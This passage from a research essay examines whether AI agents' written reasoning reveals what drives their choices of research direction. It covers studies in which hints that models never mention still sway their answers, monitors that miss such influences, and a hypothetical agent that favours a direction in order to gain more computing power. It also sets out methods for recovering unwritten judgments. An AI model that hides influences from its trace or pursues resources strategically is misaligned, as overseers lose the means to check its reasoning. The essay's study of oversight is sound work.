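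It tested this by adding a hint to exam questions and sampling many traces for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata or was a set of black squares beside an answer, sampling more traces hardly raised this chance. So one trace may omit an influence that another mentions, but some influences are almost never mentioned in any trace.

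In the invented example, the agent cites the famous laboratory in 6% of traces, so a monitor that read 16 traces would have a 1 − 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 63% chance of seeing at least one mention. A mention would alert the monitor to the laboratory's influence, but it wouldn't show how often the laboratory had influenced the agent's choice.

The same paper found that a hint the model never mentions can still change the answer through the trace. This fits the thyroid experiment, in which most of the influence had to enter while the model was writing the trace. A trace can therefore help determine the answer and still carry an influence that no reader would find in it.

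Bürger and colleagues accept that a trace has to state only the key factors, so they ignore effects of 8 points or less. They assume that a fact with a larger systematic effect is a key factor in the answers it influenced. They admit that this could be wrong, because a fact might change the answer only when the choice was already close, and "key" has no precise definition.

Suppose the agent's written reasoning rules out 38 of the 40 directions on cost and feasibility and leaves two that look equally good. The agent then chooses between them based on the famous laboratory's name. The trace includes the main factors, which may be all a manager needs to decide whether the choice is defensible. But it doesn't explain why the agent chose one finalist over the other.

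An influence on close calls also matters more when an agent makes many choices, because a consistent preference adds up, while random tie-breaks would favour famous and unknown laboratories about equally often. With an effect of 15 points, the note would gain famous laboratories about 15 extra projects for every 100 such choices, even though each trace might look reasonable on its own.

The preference could be justified, since a laboratory's record may be good evidence that its proposals will succeed. Arcuschin and colleagues make a similar point about some of the unmentioned factors they found. But if the reasoning names only the main factors and omits the preference, a research team won't know to check whether it is justified.

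### The level of a research preference

Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become monitorable at level 3.*m* when *m* is large enough. The model would then have to reason at length about the influence itself, and it would be hard to keep all of that reasoning out of the text. They limit this claim to models that write legibly, have little control over their traces and haven't had training that directly shapes what the traces contain. They didn't test the idea, but they think Emmons and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which monitors did very well, were probably at this level.

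Duzan and Stickland provide some evidence on this, although they don't use the same levels. They replaced a plain statement about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For instance, one company operated the airline under licence, and that company's ground handler had paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The model could connect the airline to the fine only by following the chain, and they made each chain long enough that the models couldn't follow it reliably without writing out their reasoning.

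On the everyday choices that could be rewritten this way, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for Grok 3 Mini. This supports the idea that longer reasoning about an influence makes it easier to detect, but the monitor still missed about half. Most models needed chains of six links, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. The monitor also had only summaries of the Claude models' traces, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text.

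A preference for one research direction over another would often be at level 0. Mule and colleagues showed that trained models can choose well without a reasoning trace when the options are already written out. If the agent has to work out budgets or plan several stages ahead, it may need a trace to choose, which would put the preference at level 1 or 2. For example, if a liking for a certain kind of project raised the estimated chance of success in the earlier GPU-hours calculation, that preference would be at level 2.

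There is less reason to expect such a liking to reach level 3.*m* for a large *m*, because an agent can recognise that a proposal resembles successful papers, or comes from a famous laboratory, by weighing cues in a single pass. Preferences that require long reasoning are more likely to be strategic. For example, an agent might favour a direction because it expects the results to persuade the team to start a second project, which would give the agent more computing power. The agent would have to plan ahead to choose the direction for that reason, and a monitor would have a better chance of finding the plan in the trace.

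## Can a judgment that was never written down still be recovered?

If an agent settles on a research direction in one forward pass, the reasons it writes afterwards are a rationalization, but a researcher may still be able to find out what decided the choice. The same unwritten judgment affects every choice the agent makes, so the researcher can look for a pattern across many choices, question the agent about it, or search its activations.

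### Fitting a formula to the choices

Psychologists worked on this problem with human experts long before language models. In policy capturing, a researcher shows someone many cases with different features, records their judgments, and finds the feature weights that best reproduce those judgments. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits Hammond (1955) and Hoffman (1960) with pointing out that weighted sums predict experts' judgments well. Henry Wallace had suggested in 1923 using such sums to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

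Suppose a team wants to know how its agent chooses between research directions. It invents 300 pairs and rates each direction low, medium or high on three features: how novel it would be to the field, how much it would cost, and how similar it is to the team's own past work. The agent sees each pair in both orders and answers with one letter. The team codes the levels as −1, 0 and 1, and writes *d* for A's level minus B's. It then looks for the weights *w* that make the agent's choices most probable in the formula

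log(P(A) / P(B)) = *w*₁*d*(novelty) + *w*₂*d*(cost) + *w*₃*d*(similarity).

This is called logistic regression. Suppose it gives weights of 0.4 for novelty, −0.5 for cost and 1.2 for similarity. The table shows these weights applied to three pairs.

| A compared with B | Novelty | Cost | Similarity | Total | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level more novel, one level costlier, two levels more similar | +0.4 | −0.5 | +2.4 | +2.3 | 91% |
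| Two levels more novel, same cost, one level less similar | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| One level more novel, two levels cheaper, equally similar | +0.4 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.4 | 80% |

The team asks why the agent chose A in the first pair, and the agent says that A is more novel. It is, but novelty added only 0.4 to the total, while similarity to past work added 2.4. If the two directions had been equally similar, the agent would have chosen A slightly less than half the time. The second pair tests the stated reason more directly, because an agent that put novelty first would usually choose A there, whereas this one usually chooses B.

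Like Goldberg's formulas for clinicians, the formula may predict the choices without describing how the agent makes them. Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic". The formula also covers only the features the team thought of. If directions similar to past work are also easier to build, and the team didn't rate ease, the weight on similarity will partly reflect any preference the agent has for easy projects.

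A more awkward problem is that different weights can lead to much the same choices. Dawes points out that *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. If the differences between options follow a bell curve, two agents with these opposite priorities will agree on about 80% of pairs. A formula could therefore predict most of an agent's choices even if its weights were the reverse of the agent's.

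The remedy is to use many cases, including plenty like the second pair, where different priorities lead to different choices. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitted weights don't predict new cases better than equal weights until there are 15 to 20 observations per feature. Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs would be enough for four or five features at most, and probably fewer, since a choice between two options carries less information than a numerical rating. Few human researchers would answer thousands of invented pairs, but a language model can do so easily.

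### Comparing the stated reason with the fitted one

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four families of models, each with and without reasoning before the answer. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The models had to name their choice and the attribute that mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

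For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to 4,800 answers and tested it on new problems. The formulas predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute that most favoured the predicted option matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. The match was no better when the model scored how decisive each attribute was in a separate session.

The 61% is hard to interpret. When the formula predicts the wrong option, the named attribute nearly always counts as a mismatch, even if the model named it correctly. But the chosen option is better on only one, two or three of the four attributes, so a model that named one of those at random would often be right.

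In all three themes, the named attribute matched the formula more often when the model reasoned first, for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5-mini's match rate on the software theme rose from 62% to 77%. The rate fell for the fourth family, Ministral, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model. Writing before choosing may therefore make the stated reason match the choice more often, even on problems that a model can settle without writing.

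### Asking a model for its weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess, then asked how much weight they gave every attribute, which is a finer report than naming one. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, so a chooser might want a small flat with low ceilings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The training examples did not include the weights, and the models answered with a single letter, so there was no reasoning trace.

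Plunkett and colleagues fitted weights to the models' choices on new options, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Answers from the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

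A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because estimating five weights from only 50 choices introduces errors that lower the correlation.

When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the models' reports for the other half became more accurate, with correlations rising to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for preferences the models already had, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would choose. For these, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

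These results show that a model can do more than rationalize a judgment it never wrote down. The models made their choices without writing out any reasoning, yet their reports contained information about those choices that a well-informed outsider couldn't have supplied. But the choices were based on simple weighted sums of five listed attributes. A real research direction doesn't come with such a list, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps with other kinds of decision.

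They also didn't establish how the models produced their reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) stresses that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model later recalls without examining how it chooses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for some degree of introspection. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks using a single vector added to its activations, and the model still showed awareness of this tendency. A team that only wants to know its agent's preferences could use either kind of report as long as it stays accurate. But a stored fact could go out of date if later training changed the preferences and not the description.

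### Choosing comes before reporting

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, which let them track the reports during training and examine the models' internals. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

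The smaller models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well, but their reports of their preferences tended to contradict their choices. Mule and colleagues trained the larger of these two, Qwen3-8B, to compare research methods. Their training was different, but a specialist model of that size might choose research directions well and still give a misleading account of its preferences.

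The difference seems to depend on where in the network the model stores its preferences. In later tests on 32 pairs of models, each built from the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B, the models that reported accurately relied most on layer 38 of 64 both to choose and to report. The inaccurate ones also relied most on layer 38 to report, but on layer 49 to choose. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that preferences have to be stored early enough to reach the model's existing machinery for putting things into words. In support of this, Qwen3-14B reported markedly better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40.

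This led to a test that doesn't require reading the report. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity between the patterns was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. If the test works outside this setting, it could help a team decide whether to believe an agent's account of why it prefers a direction, even without an independent measure of that preference. So far, it has separated accurate from inaccurate reporters only among models with simple preferences that the researchers trained into them.

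### Words the model is ready to write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to look for a model's unwritten thoughts without asking it anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's tendency to write that token, then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each token *t* its own direction *v*ₜ in that layer. If *h* is the layer's current activations, then roughly

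score of token *t* = *v*ₜ · *h*.

The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is ready to write, even if it never writes them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Another experiment had the model choose between two letters. The prompt described a series of past choices ending in A, stated whether the last one had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching. In the happy version, words such as "repeat" scored highly on the lens and the model answered A. In the sad version, "switch" scored highly and it answered B. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed both answers. The lens had therefore revealed a reason for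 a one-letter choice before the model wrote anything.

Gurnee and colleagues also made Sonnet 4.5 argue against its own preferences. They asked it to choose between options on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, yet "BUT" scored strongly right after the forced choice. On a research choice, a monitor might use a signal like this to detect that a fluent paragraph defends a direction the model doesn't favour, though not to learn why the model favours the other one.

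If a researcher applied the lens to GPT-OSS 120B just before it started its paragraph about the execution agent, words such as "bottleneck" or "feasible" might score highly. The researcher could then swap one for another word and see whether the model's choice of research direction changed. But the lens produces a list of single tokens without showing how they fit together. "Expensive" might refer to either direction, and its score doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to cost.

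A larger problem is that models use some information without representing it in a form they can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks require information about the passage's language, but continuing the text didn't depend on the representation that the lens can read.

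They also suppressed the strongest of these representations. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice exams were almost unaffected. Weighing many weak cues about two research directions may be closer to classification than to the spider question. If so, the lens could miss the kind of judgment that a model is most likely to make without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks depend on the representations they can read.

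### Forecasts that someone can score

Knowing why an agent chose a direction is different from knowing whether it chose well. A team might discover the agent's exact weights and find that they lead to poor projects. Conversely, blood tests confirmed the neonatal nurses' judgments before anyone knew which cues the nurses were using. To check whether an agent chooses well, a team needs only to compare predictions with results.

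Before work starts, the agent can give a probability that each candidate direction will reach a stated result by a stated date. For the execution agent, the result might be that training raises the highest reward within three months. Dawes recommended that clinical psychologists keep such records of their predictions, so that hindsight couldn't affect which ones they remembered. A common way to score a forecast *f* is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, then

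average score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the lowest average by stating the true probability. But useful differences between forecasts barely affect the score. In the earlier example with GPU-hours, the choice between two simple plans depended on whether an attempt had a 15% or a 20% chance of success. If the true chance is 15%, a forecast of 15% scores 0.1275 on average and a forecast of 20% scores 0.1300.

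A researcher might see forty outcomes in ten years. A 20% success rate would produce about eight successes and a 15% rate about six, but chance alone typically shifts the count by two or three. The expected gap would be twice the typical chance variation only after about 250 attempts, which would take more than sixty years at four a year. AI agents that run hundreds of small experiments could collect outcomes much faster, but those outcomes would mostly test tactical judgments.

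The record also covers only the directions that the team pursued, which is the same gap described earlier for famous laboratories. A team could fill part of the gap by giving a small budget to a few rejected directions picked at random. It could also test the agent on old projects whose results are hidden from it, as Wen and colleagues did.

Even a perfect forecasting record would not show why an agent forecasts well. One agent might understand the projects, while another might favour famous laboratories whose projects usually succeed. Their scores could be identical until the team asked about a new laboratory.

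### Asking for cost, chance and value separately

A team can also ask an agent for separate estimates of a direction's cost, its chance of working and the value of success. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded individual features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a formula based on the coded features did predict it. The doctors had noticed relevant information but lost it when they combined the features in their heads. An agent that goes straight to a single choice could lose information in the same way.

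Asking separate questions also keeps facts apart from values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and supporters and opponents brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

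For a research agent, the team could ask for each estimate in a separate session, and remove the names of laboratories before asking about the chance of success. This would keep an agent that has already picked a direction from adjusting the numbers to fit its choice. If the estimates favour the verification tasks but the agent recommends the execution agent, something the estimates don't capture may have influenced the recommendation. After enough such disagreements, the team could fit a formula to them and look for a pattern.

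Each estimate may itself be an unwritten judgment, as the 20% was in the earlier example, so splitting the choice into estimates doesn't explain it. The team can eventually check its estimates of the cost and the chance of success against results, but it may never be able to check its estimate of the value.

In Denver, the disagreement about values mattered less than it had seemed to. All but eight of the bullets were beaten by another bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. A team with separate estimates of cost, chance of success and value could shorten a list of forty research directions in the same way, by removing each one that another direction beats on all three. The choice among the rest would depend on how much the team cares about each criterion.
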